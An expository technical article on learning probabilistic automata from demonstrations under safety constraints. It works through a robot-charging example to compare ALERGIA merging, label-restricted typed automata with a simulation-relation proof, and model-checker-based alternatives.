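# Enforcing safety constraints while learning automata and policies from demonstrations

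## Automata learned from demonstrations, and how a forbidden behaviour is stated

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by showing it examples instead of programming the task. A person steers the robot arm, drives the vehicle or supplies logs of earlier missions. A learning algorithm generalises from these recordings to a model of the task, which the machine uses to plan or act. The approach suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can describe.

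Any useful model has to permit more than the demonstrators did, because the machine will meet situations they never recorded. Some of this extra behaviour may be harmful. For example, a robot that has learned two safe routes may combine parts of them into a third that no demonstrator took and a written rule forbids. The designer can enforce the rule during learning, by rejecting every generalisation step that would break it, or after learning, by removing the forbidden behaviour from the finished model. The guarantees each approach can give depend on the kind of model.

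Most methods in the field learn a policy, which is a function from situations to actions, or a reward function, which scores behaviour so that a planner can maximise the score. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, instead learn a finite automaton, which is a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. Their motivating example is an underwater vehicle that must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral. The vehicle has to remember what it has already visited, and the automaton's states record this. People can also read an automaton and prove properties of it. For example, a short computation can determine whether it allows any forbidden sequence, of any length. Neural networks are harder to check in this way, so the dispute over when to enforce a rule is easiest to follow in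 automata.

### Traces, automata and the prefix tree

Suppose a mobile robot's recordings contain three kinds of event: driving through water (w), crossing carpet, which dries the robot (c), and docking at its charger (g). Its operators have one rule, that after driving through water the robot must not charge until it has crossed carpet. In six of their ten demonstrations the robot goes straight to the charger, and in the other four it drives through water, crosses carpet, and then charges.

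The learner receives each demonstration as a trace, which is a finite sequence of observed symbols. The robot's data are therefore six copies of "g" and four of "w c g", and all ten traces obey the rule.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite set of states and a finite alphabet of symbols. One state is the start, and some states are accepting. Each state has at most one arrow per symbol, leading to a next state. A run of a trace begins at the start state and follows the arrow for each of the trace's symbols in turn. The DFA accepts the trace if the run ends in an accepting state. It rejects the trace if the run ends in any other state or reaches a state with no arrow for the next symbol. The automaton's language is the set of traces it accepts.

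A probabilistic DFA, or PDFA, puts numbers on this diagram. In the definition that Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *FlexFringe*, use for their open-source learning package, every state has a probability for each symbol and a probability of stopping, and these add up to 1. The probability of a trace is the product of the symbol probabilities along its run, multiplied by the stopping probability of the state where it ends. A PDFA accepts the traces to which it gives a probability above zero. (Watanabe and colleagues make the symbol probabilities alone add up to 1 and keep stopping separate; for the robot's automaton the two conventions give the same figures.)

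*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) uses probabilities to record demonstrators' preferences. In one example, a tower of three blocks must end with the green block on top. The automaton allows either the red or the yellow block to be placed first, and its probabilities show which one the demonstrators tended to choose.

Learning starts from an automaton that does not generalise at all. The prefix tree has one node for every beginning of a demonstrated trace, and it accepts exactly the demonstrated traces. Each node carries a count of the demonstrations that pass through it or end there. For the robot it looks like this:

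```
root (10) --g--> g (6, all stop here)
    |
    +------w--> w (4) --c--> wc (4) --g--> wcg (4, all stop here)
```

Each node takes its name from the symbols that lead to it, so node wc is where the robot stands after water and carpet.

### State merging, step by step

To generalise, the learner treats pairs of nodes as one. If two nodes appear to have the same future, the reasoning goes, they are probably the same underlying situation reached by different routes. Finding a smallest automaton that fits a sample is NP-hard, as Verwer and Hammerschmidt note, and even approximating one is hard, so practical algorithms merge greedily, one pair at a time. Most of them work within a scheme of colours:

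1. Build the prefix tree. Colour the root red and its children blue, and leave the other nodes white. Red states are settled parts of the final automaton, blue states are the current candidates, and white states wait.
2. Choose a blue state. Some algorithms take the one nearest the root, others the one with the highest count.
3. Compare the blue state with the red states, using a compatibility test. The algorithms differ mainly in this test.
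4. If a red state passes, merge. The arrow that led to the blue state now leads to the red one, and the learner adds the counts together. If both states had an arrow for the same symbol, the two targets must merge as well, since a DFA allows only one next state per symbol. This repeats down the two subtrees. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call each such consequence an implied merge.
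5. If no red state passes, colour the blue state red. Either way, every uncoloured child of a red state turns blue, and the loop returns to step 2.
6. When no blue states remain, divide each count by the total for its state. The frequencies become probabilities, and the result is a PDFA.

Merging two states can add traces to the automaton's language but never removes any, because the merged state keeps all the transitions of both. New traces arise when a path into one of the original states continues along a path out of the other. A forbidden trace introduced by one merge therefore remains after all later merges unless someone intervenes.

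### The ALERGIA test

How much the learner generalises is up to the compatibility test, a point that *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking* (2016) makes explicitly. The classic one belongs to ALERGIA, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994. It compares two states symbol by symbol. Suppose that n1 demonstrations visit the first state and that f1 of them continue with a given symbol, and let n2 and f2 be the same counts for the second state. The states pass on that symbol if

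|f1/n1 − f2/n2| < √(½ ln(2/a)) × (1/√n1 + 1/√n2).

The user sets the parameter a to a number between 0 and 1. ALERGIA applies the same inequality to the frequency of stopping, then repeats the whole comparison for each pair of successors that the two states reach on a common symbol. If any comparison fails, the two states are incompatible. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) describes this recursion for a variant of the algorithm that omits the stopping comparison.

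The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. After n visits to a state, an observed frequency lies within √(ln(2/a)/(2n)) of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − a. The threshold is the sum of two such margins, one for each state. If two states have the same true probability, their observed frequencies will seldom differ by more than the threshold.

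So the test guards against keeping apart two states that belong together, but not equally against merging two states that differ, and it favours a merge when evidence is lacking. With a = 0.05, the first factor is about 1.36, so the threshold for two states with seven visits each is 1.03. Since two frequencies cannot differ by more than 1, these states pass the test whatever the demonstrations contain.

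The test discriminates well when there is plenty of data. De la Higuera (2013), in *Learning probabilistic finite automata*, works through a sample of 1,000 strings over the symbols a and b, also at 0.05. The root and the node for "a" stop with nearly equal frequencies, 490/1000 and 128/257, and their other frequencies agree just as closely, so ALERGIA merges them. The enlarged root then stops with frequency 660/1341 and the node for "b" with 225/340. The gap of about 0.17 exceeds the threshold of 0.11, so ALERGIA keeps these two separate. The learned automaton has two states.

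Thollard, Dupont and de la Higuera (2000), in *Probabilistic DFA Inference Using Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Minimality*, proposed MDI as an alternative to ALERGIA, objecting that ALERGIA's purely local comparisons put no explicit bound on the learned automaton's Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) from the demonstrations. MDI tries each merge provisionally and keeps it only if the automaton shrinks enough relative to the increase in this divergence. It did significantly better than ALERGIA on language models for a travel information task.

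### What the robot learns without the rule

We run ALERGIA on the robot's tree with a = 0.05 and no mention of water or charging. The blue states are g and w, and g is tested first because it is more frequent. All six demonstrations that reach g stop there, and none of the ten stops at the root, so the stopping frequencies differ by 1. This narrowly exceeds the threshold of 0.98 for counts of 10 and 6, so the pair fails the test and g turns red.

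Next comes w, which the learner compares with the root:

| | Root (10 visits) | Node w (4 visits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with w | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Continue with c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue with g | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is 1.36 × (1/√10 + 1/√4), or about 1.11. With so few visits, no difference between the two nodes could exceed it, so they pass even though they have no continuation in common. They also have no shared successors to compare, so they merge, and the arrow for w becomes a loop from the root to itself.

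The merged automaton accepts the forbidden trace "w g". From the merged state, the robot can follow w back to the same state and then follow the g arrow that the root already had.

One blue state remains, wc, with four visits. The merged root now has 14. The threshold for this pair is 1.04, so again they must pass on every frequency, and their successors on g agree exactly, since every demonstration that reaches either one stops there. Merging wc into the root brings those two successors together as an implied merge. The learner has finished, with two states left. One is final, and every trace that reaches it stops. The other has 18 visits, never stops, and has these probabilities:

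| Symbol | Probability | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| g | 10/18 | final state |
| w | 4/18 | itself |
| c | 4/18 | itself |

This automaton accepts any sequence of water and carpet events followed by a charge. It gives "w g" a probability of 4/18 × 10/18, or about 0.12. The demonstrated trace "w c g" gets 0.03, although it made up four in ten demonstrations. The robot breaks the rule whenever the last event before charging is w, which happens in 2/9 of traces drawn from the learned distribution.

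Ten demonstrations are arguably too few, and practitioners take precautions against such merges. With twenty demonstrations in the same proportions, the threshold for the root and w would fall to 0.78, and ALERGIA would keep them separate. The learned automaton would then accept "g", "w c g", "w c w c g" and so on, all of which obey the rule. Raising a to 0.95 has the same effect on the original ten. Verwer and Hammerschmidt had to make the same change in their demonstration with 20 traces, because FlexFringe merged everything into a single state at its default of 0.01. De la Higuera sets a minimum count of 30 before a state becomes an ordinary candidate for merging, and FlexFringe can set rare states aside as "sinks".

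These precautions make accidents less likely, but some nodes will always have little data, because a prefix tree has frequently visited nodes near its root and rarely visited ones further out. Verwer and Hammerschmidt observe that ALERGIA will nearly always merge the rare ones. More data also help only to the extent that the demonstrators' behaviour reveals the rule. If they charge in only one dry step out of twenty and otherwise behave much the same wet or dry, the only evidence of the rule is a difference of 0.05 in the frequency of g. The test needs about 3,000 visits to each state to detect a difference that small.

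### Why positive examples do not show where to stop

Every demonstration is a positive example, showing something the robot may do. Any set of positive examples is consistent with two extreme automata: the prefix tree, which accepts only the demonstrations, and an automaton with a single accepting state and a loop for every symbol, which accepts every trace. A long series of merges leads from the first to the second, and no demonstration can contradict a merge, because merging never removes a trace. A preference for small automata favours more merging, and so a more permissive result. Only the compatibility test limits this, and it measures how similar the demonstrated behaviour is from two states, not whether the traces added by merging them are permitted.

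*Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) gives a class of algorithms that, with a large enough sample, identify the structure of the smallest automaton that generates the data. *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Clark and Thollard, 2004) shows that a variant of state merging gets close to the true distribution, with high probability, from a sample of polynomial size. This result requires bounds on the expected length of traces and on how hard the states are to tell apart. If the demonstrators always obey the rule, the automaton that generates their behaviour produces no violations, so a learner that recovers it exactly is safe.

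Closeness is weaker than exact recovery, though. Clark and Thollard measure error by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the true distribution never breaks the rule and the learned one breaks it with probability e. The divergence from the true distribution to the learned one is then at least −ln(1 − e), which is roughly e when e is small. A learner with a divergence of 0.01 could therefore send the robot to its charger wet about once in a hundred runs. An operator who wants this never to happen needs some other source of information.

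Negative examples are an obvious way to state a forbidden behaviour. RPNI, an older algorithm for non-probabilistic automata, learns from both positive and negative examples. It allows a merge only if the resulting automaton still rejects every negative string, as Linard (2018) describes in *Learning Several Languages from Labeled Strings*. With "w g" as a negative example, RPNI could not have merged the root with w.

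Baert and colleagues call collecting negative demonstrations challenging and dangerous, since somebody would have to dock a wet robot on purpose. Verwer and Hammerschmidt meet the same shortage in software logs, which record only what a system does. Each negative example also excludes only one trace for certain. A learner that must reject "w g" may still accept "w w g" or "c w g". Of the 59,049 possible traces of ten symbols, 41,338 break the robot's rule, and the number grows without limit as traces get longer.

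Watanabe and colleagues describe a safety property as standing for a potentially infinite set of negative demonstrations. A written rule covers all of them, so the robot's operators do not need to act out any.

### Safety and liveness

Not every requirement can be used this way. Computer scientists divide requirements on behaviour over time into safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. They differ in when a violation becomes certain. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it already does, and no continuation can undo the violation. This is the case once the robot has produced "w g".

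"The robot eventually charges" is a liveness property. However long the robot has wandered, it might still charge at the next step, so no finite prefix of a run proves that the property has failed. A learner therefore cannot use a single violating step to identify and reject the merge responsible for the failure.

The word "until" in the robot's rule can mean two things. "No charging until carpet" might require the robot to reach a carpet at some point, which would be a liveness requirement. The operators mean only the prohibition, so a robot that drives into a puddle and stays there has not broken the rule, and the trace "w" is allowed. The learned automaton, rather than the rule, captures task completion, since its final state can be reached only after a charge.

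### From a rule to a safety automaton

A rule must be written in a formal language before an algorithm can use it. Watanabe and colleagues use safe linear temporal logic, a fragment of a logic that engineers have long used to specify how systems should behave over time. Its formulas use "and" and "or" to combine basic statements, each true or false at a given step, and the negations of those statements. It also has two operators for time, X for "at the next step" and G for "at this step and every later one". Implication needs no operator of its own, since "if p then q" is the same as "not p, or q".

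A formula may negate a basic statement but not a whole temporal formula. With unrestricted negation, the logic could again express liveness properties, because denying that something is always false means claiming that it is eventually true.

Watanabe and colleagues give their underwater vehicle the rule G(coral → X ¬coral): whenever it is at a reef, it must be somewhere else one step later. The robot's rule takes almost the same form:

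G(w → X ¬g)

In words, a charge never comes immediately after water. This is equivalent to the operators' rule, which forbids charging at any time between water and the next carpet, because each step has exactly one of three symbols. If a trace has a charge after water with no carpet in between, consider the first such charge. Any steps between the water and that charge must also be water, so the symbol just before the charge is w, which the formula forbids. With a fourth symbol, say for bare floor, the equivalence would fail, because "water, floor, charge" would satisfy the formula but break the rule.

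Formulas of this kind describe infinite traces, while demonstrations and runs are finite. A finite trace therefore counts as safe if it has not yet violated the formula.

The translation into an automaton goes by way of the violations. First build a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that break the rule. For the robot it has three states: Dry, where it starts; Wet; and Broken, which a charge in Wet leads to and which no symbol leaves. Only Broken is accepting. Then exchange accepting and non-accepting states, so that Dry and Wet accept and Broken does not. Finally, drop Broken, since no safe trace can pass through it. The result is the safety automaton, a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that do not violate the rule:

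| State | On w | On c | On g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Wet | Dry | Dry |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | no move |

The one transition missing from the table encodes the whole rule. Both states accept, so the automaton rejects a trace only when the trace requires that transition.

The safety automaton accepts the demonstrations: "g" stays in Dry throughout, and "w c g" goes from Dry to Wet, back to Dry, and then charges. It rejects "w g" because Wet has no transition on "g". Watanabe and colleagues require that a learned automaton's language share no trace with the set of violations. The automaton learned without this constraint breaks the requirement because it accepts "w g" and infinitely many other violations. They suggest either refusing certain merges during learning or intersecting the finished automaton with the safety automaton.

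An automaton that accepts nothing satisfies every safety property. The difficulty is to accept the ten demonstrations, and a sensible range of behaviour beyond them, without accepting a violation. ALERGIA went wrong when it merged the root, where the robot is dry, with node w, where it is wet, because the merged state does not record whether the robot is wet or dry.

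## The case for refusing unsafe merges during learning

ALERGIA would have avoided this error if each node of the prefix tree had been labeled wet or dry to record the robot's condition there. The algorithm could then block merges between wet and dry nodes, however similar their counts. In 2021, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* and argued that the learned automaton never accepts a violation.

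They argue that a rule should constrain the intermediate steps of learning, because each merge sums the counts of the merged states and later comparisons use those sums. After ALERGIA had merged the root with w, the counts no longer separated what the demonstrators did on dry ground from what they did after water, so the learner compared wc with the mixture. Deleting the forbidden transition from the finished automaton would not separate those counts again, whereas refusing the merge keeps them separate from the start.

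### Typed automata

Researchers restricted merges with outside knowledge before they applied the idea to safety. In *Learning Languages with Help*, Kermorvant and de la Higuera (2002) studied learners that receive information beyond the strings themselves, such as a larger, known language that contains the hidden one, or the fact that every string has a type. They found that good additional information can drastically reduce the number of examples needed to identify the language.

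A typed automaton is an ordinary automaton with an added function that assigns a single type to each state. *Construction de Modèles de Langages par Inférence d'Automates Typés* (Kermorvant, de la Higuera and Dupont, 2003) describes the 2002 proposal, in which a domain expert supplies the types by building a second automaton. The learner may merge two states only if they have the same type, which takes constant time to check.

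Kermorvant, de la Higuera and Dupont replaced the expert with software that labels words. In "I want a flight", for example, the node after "want" has type "verb", so it may not merge with the node after "flight", which has type "noun". They trained typed automata on 13,044 requests for air travel information. The best ones, which used statistical word clusters instead of parts of speech as types, predicted the next word about as well as the leading statistical language models of the time.

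According to Kermorvant and colleagues, such prior knowledge shrinks the set of automata to search, can make up for missing counterexamples, and can impose real-world constraints on the learned language. The robot's small tree shows the first benefit. Its five nodes can be grouped into states in 52 ways, ignoring whether the result is deterministic, but only 15 of these keep the wet node apart from the four dry ones.

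A prefix must have the same type in every string that begins with it, so its type cannot depend on what comes later. Kermorvant and colleagues call this a strong condition for natural language, where programs that tag parts of speech usually look at the words on both sides. A safety automaton meets the condition because it is deterministic and reads a trace from left to right.

The 2021 paper does not cite this work, but it uses the merging rule for typed automata, with the states of a safety automaton as the types. The rule also fits a pattern that *State-merging DFA Induction Algorithms with Mandatory Merge Constraints* (Lambeau, Damas and Dupont, 2008) describes, in which negative strings already make some pairs of states incompatible and domain knowledge can add more such pairs. Watanabe and colleagues contribute the connection to temporal logic and an argument that the learned automaton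 is safe.

### Labelling the prefix tree

The algorithm adds one step before merging and one condition during it:

1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton, and minimise it so that no two of its states are interchangeable.
2. Build the prefix tree from the demonstrations.
3. Run the prefix of each node through the safety automaton, and label the node with the state reached.
4. Run any state-merging learner, but allow a merge only if the two states have equal labels. The merged state keeps the common label.

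With labels in brackets, the robot's tree looks like this:

```
root [Dry] (10) --g--> g [Dry] (6, all stop here)
    |
    +--w--> w [Wet] (4) --c--> wc [Dry] (4) --g--> wcg [Dry] (4, all stop here)
```

Each intermediate state is a pair (T, s), where T is the set of tree nodes merged so far and s is their shared label. The learner merges two states only if their labels match and they also pass its usual test, such as ALERGIA's inequality or MDI's divergence criterion.

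Existing software needs little change to refuse unsafe merges. AALpy, an open-source library for learning automata, lets the user supply the compatibility test as a function of two nodes. Von Berg and Aichernig list additional constraints from domain knowledge among the intended uses of this feature. Once the nodes have their labels, the constraint is a single comparison inside that function.

### What the robot learns with the rule

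Suppose ALERGIA processes the ten demonstrations again, with a = 0.05 as before. It first compares g with the root. Both are dry, so their labels allow a merge, but their stopping frequencies still differ too much, so g turns red.

The learner considers w next. Both red states are dry and w is wet, so the learner refuses to merge w with either, regardless of the counts. Node w turns red and its child wc turns blue.

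The learner tries the red states in the order in which they turned red, so it compares wc with the root first. Both are dry. The root continues with w in 0.4 of its visits and with g in 0.6, while wc always continues with g. The differences of 0.4 lie well below the threshold of 1.11, and the successors on g agree exactly, so the two states merge. The implied merge joins g and wcg, which are both dry. No blue states remain, and the learned automaton has three states:

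| State | Label | On w | On c | On g | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {root, wc} (start) | Dry | 4/14, to {w} | none | 10/14, to {g, wcg} | 0 |
| {w} | Wet | none | 1, to {root, wc} | none | 0 |
| {g, wcg} | Dry | none | none | none | 1 |

It accepts the traces that repeat "w c" zero or more times and then end with a charge, usually written (w c)* g. The trace "g" has probability 10/14 = 5/7, or about 0.71, and "w c g" has probability 4/14 × 1 × 10/14 = 10/49, or about 0.20. The remaining 4/49 belongs to longer traces such as "w c w c g". The forbidden trace "w g" has probability zero.

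ALERGIA can learn this language from ten demonstrations with the rule, but needed twenty without it. Kermorvant and de la Higuera described this kind of reduction.

The probabilities still differ from the demonstrated frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4. Merging wc with the root treats a robot that has just crossed the carpet as if it faced the same choice as at the start, although in all four demonstrations it went on to charge. That may be a poor generalisation, but it breaks no rule, so only the statistical test could have prevented the merge.

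### Simulation relations

To argue that the method always produces a safe result, and not just in one case, Watanabe and colleagues use a simulation relation, which shows that one automaton can match every move of another.

Let A and B be automata. A simulation relation R between them is a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a state of A and t is a state of B, with these properties:

- (a) The start state of A and the start state of B form a pair in R.
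- (b) If (s, t) is in R and A has an arrow from s to s′ on some symbol, then B has an arrow from t on the same symbol to a state t′ such that (s′, t′) is in R.
- (c) If (s, t) is in R and s is accepting, then t is accepting.

For the robot, let A be the learned automaton and B the safety automaton, and pair each learned state with its label. The start states form a pair, as (a) requires. The learned automaton has three arrows to check for (b). The symbol w leads from the start to {w}, and the safety automaton moves from Dry to Wet. The symbol g leads from the start to the final state, and the safety automaton stays in Dry. The symbol c leads from {w} back to the start, and the safety automaton returns from Wet to Dry. Property (c) holds because every state of a safety automaton accepts.

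No such relation exists for the automaton that ALERGIA learned without the rule. Property (a) pairs its merged state with Dry. On w, the merged state loops back to itself while the safety automaton moves to Wet, so (b) requires the merged state to be paired with Wet too. But the merged state has an arrow on g and Wet has none, so this pair violates (b).

**Theorem.** If there is a simulation relation between A and B, then B accepts every trace that A accepts.

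*Proof.* Take any trace that A accepts, and let both automata read it one symbol at a time. The claim is that after every symbol B still has a run, and that the current states of A and B form a pair in R. Before the first symbol this is property (a). If the claim holds after k symbols and A follows an arrow on the next one, then (b) supplies a matching arrow for B, and the new states again form a pair. So the claim holds after k + 1 symbols, and by induction it holds at the end of the trace. There A is in an accepting state, so by (c) B is in one too. ∎

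When B is the safety automaton, the theorem implies that A accepts no violation. The learner therefore needs to ensure that a simulation relation exists when merging ends.

### Why no permitted merge breaks the relation

If every demonstration obeys the rule, the prefix tree has a simulation relation from the outset, which pairs each node with its label. The root represents the empty prefix, so its label is the safety automaton's start state. Each arrow adds one symbol to the prefix, and the safety automaton moves on that symbol from the first node's label to the second's.

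The remaining step is to show that merging two states with equal labels preserves the relation. The 2021 paper states this as a lemma without proof. Watanabe and colleagues prove it briefly in the extended article by showing that the safety automaton can match every transition that exists before the merge, and that merging two nodes with the same safety state preserves those matches.

The learner compared labels only for the first pair of states, not for the pairs further down the tree that must merge as a result. If one of those pairs had different labels, say one wet and one dry, the merged state would no longer have a single label.

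The following argument, an addition to the published proof, shows that this cannot happen. Write L(q) for the label of a state q, and write next(t, x) for the state that the safety automaton reaches from t on the symbol x. The property to preserve is that for every arrow from a state q to a state q′ on a symbol x,

L(q′) = next(L(q), x).

The prefix tree has this property, because that is how its nodes received their labels. Suppose that the current automaton has it too, and that the learner merges two states p and q with L(p) = L(q). If both have an arrow on x, to p′ and q′ respectively, then

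L(p′) = next(L(p), x) = next(L(q), x) = L(q′).

The middle equality holds because the safety automaton is deterministic, meaning that each symbol leads from a given state to only one next state. So the implied merge also joins states with equal labels. The same reasoning applies to any further merges it forces, and these must end because the automaton is finite. All the nodes merged into one state therefore share a label. Every transition in the new automaton comes from a transition in the old one with the same symbol, start label and end label, so the property still holds.

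By induction it holds after any number of merges. Turning counts into probabilities adds no arrows, so it holds for the finished PDFA as well. Pairing each state with its label is then a simulation relation, and by the theorem the PDFA accepts no trace that violates the rule. ∎

von Berg and Aichernig use the same kind of reasoning to keep a learned automaton a Moore machine, one whose output depends only on the state it enters. The prefix tree has the Moore property at the start, the learner rejects merges that would break it, and so the result has it too. Their library tests every pair in a chain of implied merges and abandons the whole merge if any pair fails. The merge routine that Verwer and Hammerschmidt describe for FlexFringe does likewise. For safety labels one comparison at the top is sufficient, since the pairs below it always match.

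### What the guarantee does not depend on

The proof does not use the statistical test, so it holds for ALERGIA, MDI and any other learner of this family, at every parameter setting and with any number of demonstrations. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of the merging parameter an open problem. Under the constraint, a poor choice can still make the automaton inaccurate or too permissive about the task, but it cannot make it break the rule.

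Suppose, as an extreme case, that the statistical test always passes. An unconstrained learner would merge the robot's whole tree into a single state that accepts every trace. The constrained learner would stop at two states, one for each label. Its automaton would retain nothing of the task, since it would accept "g g" and even the empty trace, but it would still reject "w g". In general, the most permissive automaton the constrained learner can produce is the part of the safety automaton that the demonstrations pass through.

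The guarantee also holds at every intermediate stage, so an operator who stops the learner early still gets a safe automaton. It covers unfinished runs too, because the safety automaton matches the learned automaton after every symbol. A robot that follows the learned automaton and breaks down halfway has therefore not violated the rule.

### Every state can still finish

A safe automaton is of little use if a robot following it can get stuck. Refusing merges never causes this, because every state of the learned automaton can still reach an accepting state.

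Every node of the prefix tree lies on some demonstrated trace, so each node has a path to one where a demonstration ends. Merging removes no transitions, and a merged state accepts if any of its nodes did, so a path to an accepting state remains after every merge.

Each arrow was used by at least one demonstration, so each has a probability above zero, and from every state there is some chance of reaching an end. A run drawn at random from the learned distribution therefore eventually stops with probability 1.

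Refusing unsafe merges does not ensure that a particular robot can complete the task in a particular place. In the 2021 paper, a planner combines the learned automaton with a model of the robot and its surroundings, then searches for the most probable accepted trace that the robot can produce. Any trace the planner finds obeys the rule, but it finds none if a wall blocks the way to the charger.

### Where the guarantee stops

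The proof assumes that no demonstration violates the rule. Suppose an operator docked the robot while it was wet and recorded "w g". The safety automaton has no move on g from Wet, so the last node of that demonstration has no label, and the construction fails before merging begins. The prefix tree already accepts this trace and merging never removes one, so a different merging rule would not help, and someone must discard or repair the recording first.

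The constraint also covers only safety, not liveness. In the example, the learner compared wc with the root before comparing it with g. In the other order, it would have merged wc with g, since both are dry and the statistical test could not have prevented the merge. With six and four visits, the threshold is 1.23, but frequencies can differ by at most 1. The resulting automaton accepts "w c", in which the robot drives through water, dries itself on the carpet and stops without charging. This breaks no safety rule, but the robot fails at its task. One automaton that Watanabe and colleagues learned under a similar constraint did require a charge, but their proof does not guarantee this.

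Typed automata suggest a partial remedy, because the theorem does not require every state of B to accept. A designer could replace the safety automaton with a DFA whose only accepting state is a third state, Charged, which the robot enters when it charges dry. The nodes g and wcg would then have the label Charged and wc would have the label Dry, so the learner could not merge wc with g. Every accepting state of the learned automaton would contain a node where some demonstration ended, so it would have the label Charged. Property (c) would hold, and every accepted trace would end with a charge. However, a robot could still alternate between water and carpet forever, so this does not guarantee that it eventually charges.

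The last limitation is that the learner uses data inefficiently. It keeps states apart when they differ only in their safety label, even if merging them would do no harm. Suppose some demonstrations go "c c g" because the robot crosses two strips of carpet on its way to the charger. The node after the first c is dry and node w is wet, but the demonstrators cross carpet and then charge from both. Merging the two nodes would add no new traces, and therefore no forbidden ones. The learner still keeps them separate, so it estimates the same behaviour twice, each time from part of the data.

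This drawback grows with the amount of history the rule depends on. Watanabe and colleagues also use a rule that lets a wet robot charge without crossing carpet if it has first stayed out of the water for ten consecutive steps. The safety automaton has to count those steps, and it has 12 states. A robot three steps out of the water and a robot four steps out have different labels, so their states can never merge, even if the demonstrators treated the two situations alike. Minimising the safety automaton removes only labels that don't affect what the rule allows, so these labels remain, because one robot may charge a step sooner than the other.

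Equal labels are thus sufficient for safety but not necessary. A simulation relation may pair one learned state with several safety states, as long as the safety automaton can match all of the learned state's moves from each of them. In the example with two strips of carpet, the merged state could be paired with both Dry and Wet, since its only arrow is on c, which both allow. A learner would have to examine the merged automaton, not just the two labels, to find out that the merge is harmless.

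## The case for checking every hypothesis, or solving for a safe automaton

Label matching blocks some harmless merges, as it did with the two strips of carpet. A learner can find these by trying each merge provisionally and testing the resulting automaton. This takes longer than comparing two labels, but a test can cover properties that labels cannot express. Alternatively, a solver can replace merging and search for the smallest automaton that fits both the demonstrations and the rule.

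### Testing each merged automaton

For a safety property, the test runs the learned automaton and the safety automaton side by side from their start states. It matches each arrow leaving the learned state with an arrow on the same symbol from the safety state, and records the pair of states they reach. If the safety automaton has no such arrow, the symbols read so far break the rule. If no new pairs remain and no violation was found, the recorded pairs form a simulation relation, so the automaton is safe. In the carpet example, merging node w with the node after the first c of "c c g" passes this test.

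Testing a single proposed merge may require visiting every pair of a learned state and a safety state. With 1,000 learned states and the 12-state rule about staying out of the water, that is up to 12,000 pairs.

The extra freedom can also let a harmless merge block a more useful one. Under label matching, the node after the first c could have merged with the root, since both are dry, and the robot would have learned that it may cross any number of carpets before charging. Once that node has merged with w, it can no longer merge with the root, because w would then merge with the root too and the automaton would accept "w g".

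*An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (Neider and Topcu, 2016) describes the general pattern, following earlier work by Garg and colleagues. The learner starts from an automaton that has some property p. It merges two states, along with any implied merges, and tests whether the result still has p. If the test fails, the learner goes back to the last automaton that passed, so every automaton it keeps, including the final one, has p.

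The property p can be anything an algorithm can decide. For RPNI, the older learner that uses negative examples, p requires the automaton to accept every positive example and reject every negative one. Neider and Topcu needed a more complicated property. In their games, a robot must stay in a safe area whatever an opponent does. The learned automaton accepts a set of positions, written as strings, within which the robot can always remain. If the automaton accepts a position where the robot moves next, it must also accept at least one position the robot can move to.

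The prefix tree may not satisfy a property of this kind, because the examples may not include any of the required next positions. Neider and Topcu therefore use a solver to choose additional strings before merging begins. This step is unnecessary for a safety rule that the demonstrations obey.

### Letting a model checker find the negative examples

A model checker determines whether every run of a finite automaton satisfies a temporal formula and, if not, produces a run that violates it. In *Inferring Finite-State Models with Temporal Constraints*, Walkinshaw and Bogdanov (2008) added such formulas to a state-merging learner to reconstruct models of existing software from recorded executions. They point out that a short formula can express a constraint that might otherwise take thousands of recordings to identify.

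Ulyantsev, Buzhinsky and Shalyto (2016), in *Exact Finite-State Machine Identification from Scenarios and Temporal Properties*, later implemented the method themselves. They describe it as a loop:

1. Run a state-merging learner on the traces, and check each merge against the formulas.
2. Look for contradictions between the current hypothesis and the formulas.
3. Add the contradicting traces to the data as negative examples, and run the learner again.

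For the robot, the model checker would find the violation "w g", so nobody would have to supply it as a negative example. Storing counterexamples also reduces calls to the model checker, because the learner can reject any merge that would admit a stored one.

The user can supply the formulas at the start or add them while the learner runs. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov encourage users to add new ones as the hypotheses converge. This suits users who find it easier to recognise a mistake in a draft model than to list every rule in advance.

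### Sparing the user questions

A user who cannot write formulas may still be able to judge examples. Damas, Lambeau and colleagues, in *Generating Annotated Behavior Models from End-User Scenarios* (2005), built a learner that relies on such judgments, as part of a project to produce web applications from users' descriptions. The user supplies scenarios, which are traces of desired or undesired behaviour. The learner merges states much as RPNI does, but when a merge would give a state new outgoing arrows, it shows the user a scenario that the merge would permit. If the user rejects the scenario, the learner discards the merge. For instance, the robot's operator would have to say whether the robot may charge straight after driving through water.

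The number of questions could become large in web applications. Damas, Lambeau and van Lamsweerde, in *Scenarios, Goals, and State Machines* (2006), reduced it by giving the learner more information about the system. Their running example is a train whose doors must stay closed while it moves. They attach several kinds of label to each node of the prefix tree:

- The values of fluents, which are facts that events switch on and off. "Moving", for example, becomes true when the train starts and false when it stops.
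- The current state of any external component whose behaviour the designer already knows, such as the alarm sensor.
- For each safety goal or known property of the surroundings, the state of a DFA that detects violations.

The learner considers merging two nodes only if all their labels agree. The labels for goals serve the same purpose as Dry and Wet. Damas and colleagues derived them from temporal logic fifteen years before Watanabe and colleagues applied the idea to probabilistic automata in 2021.

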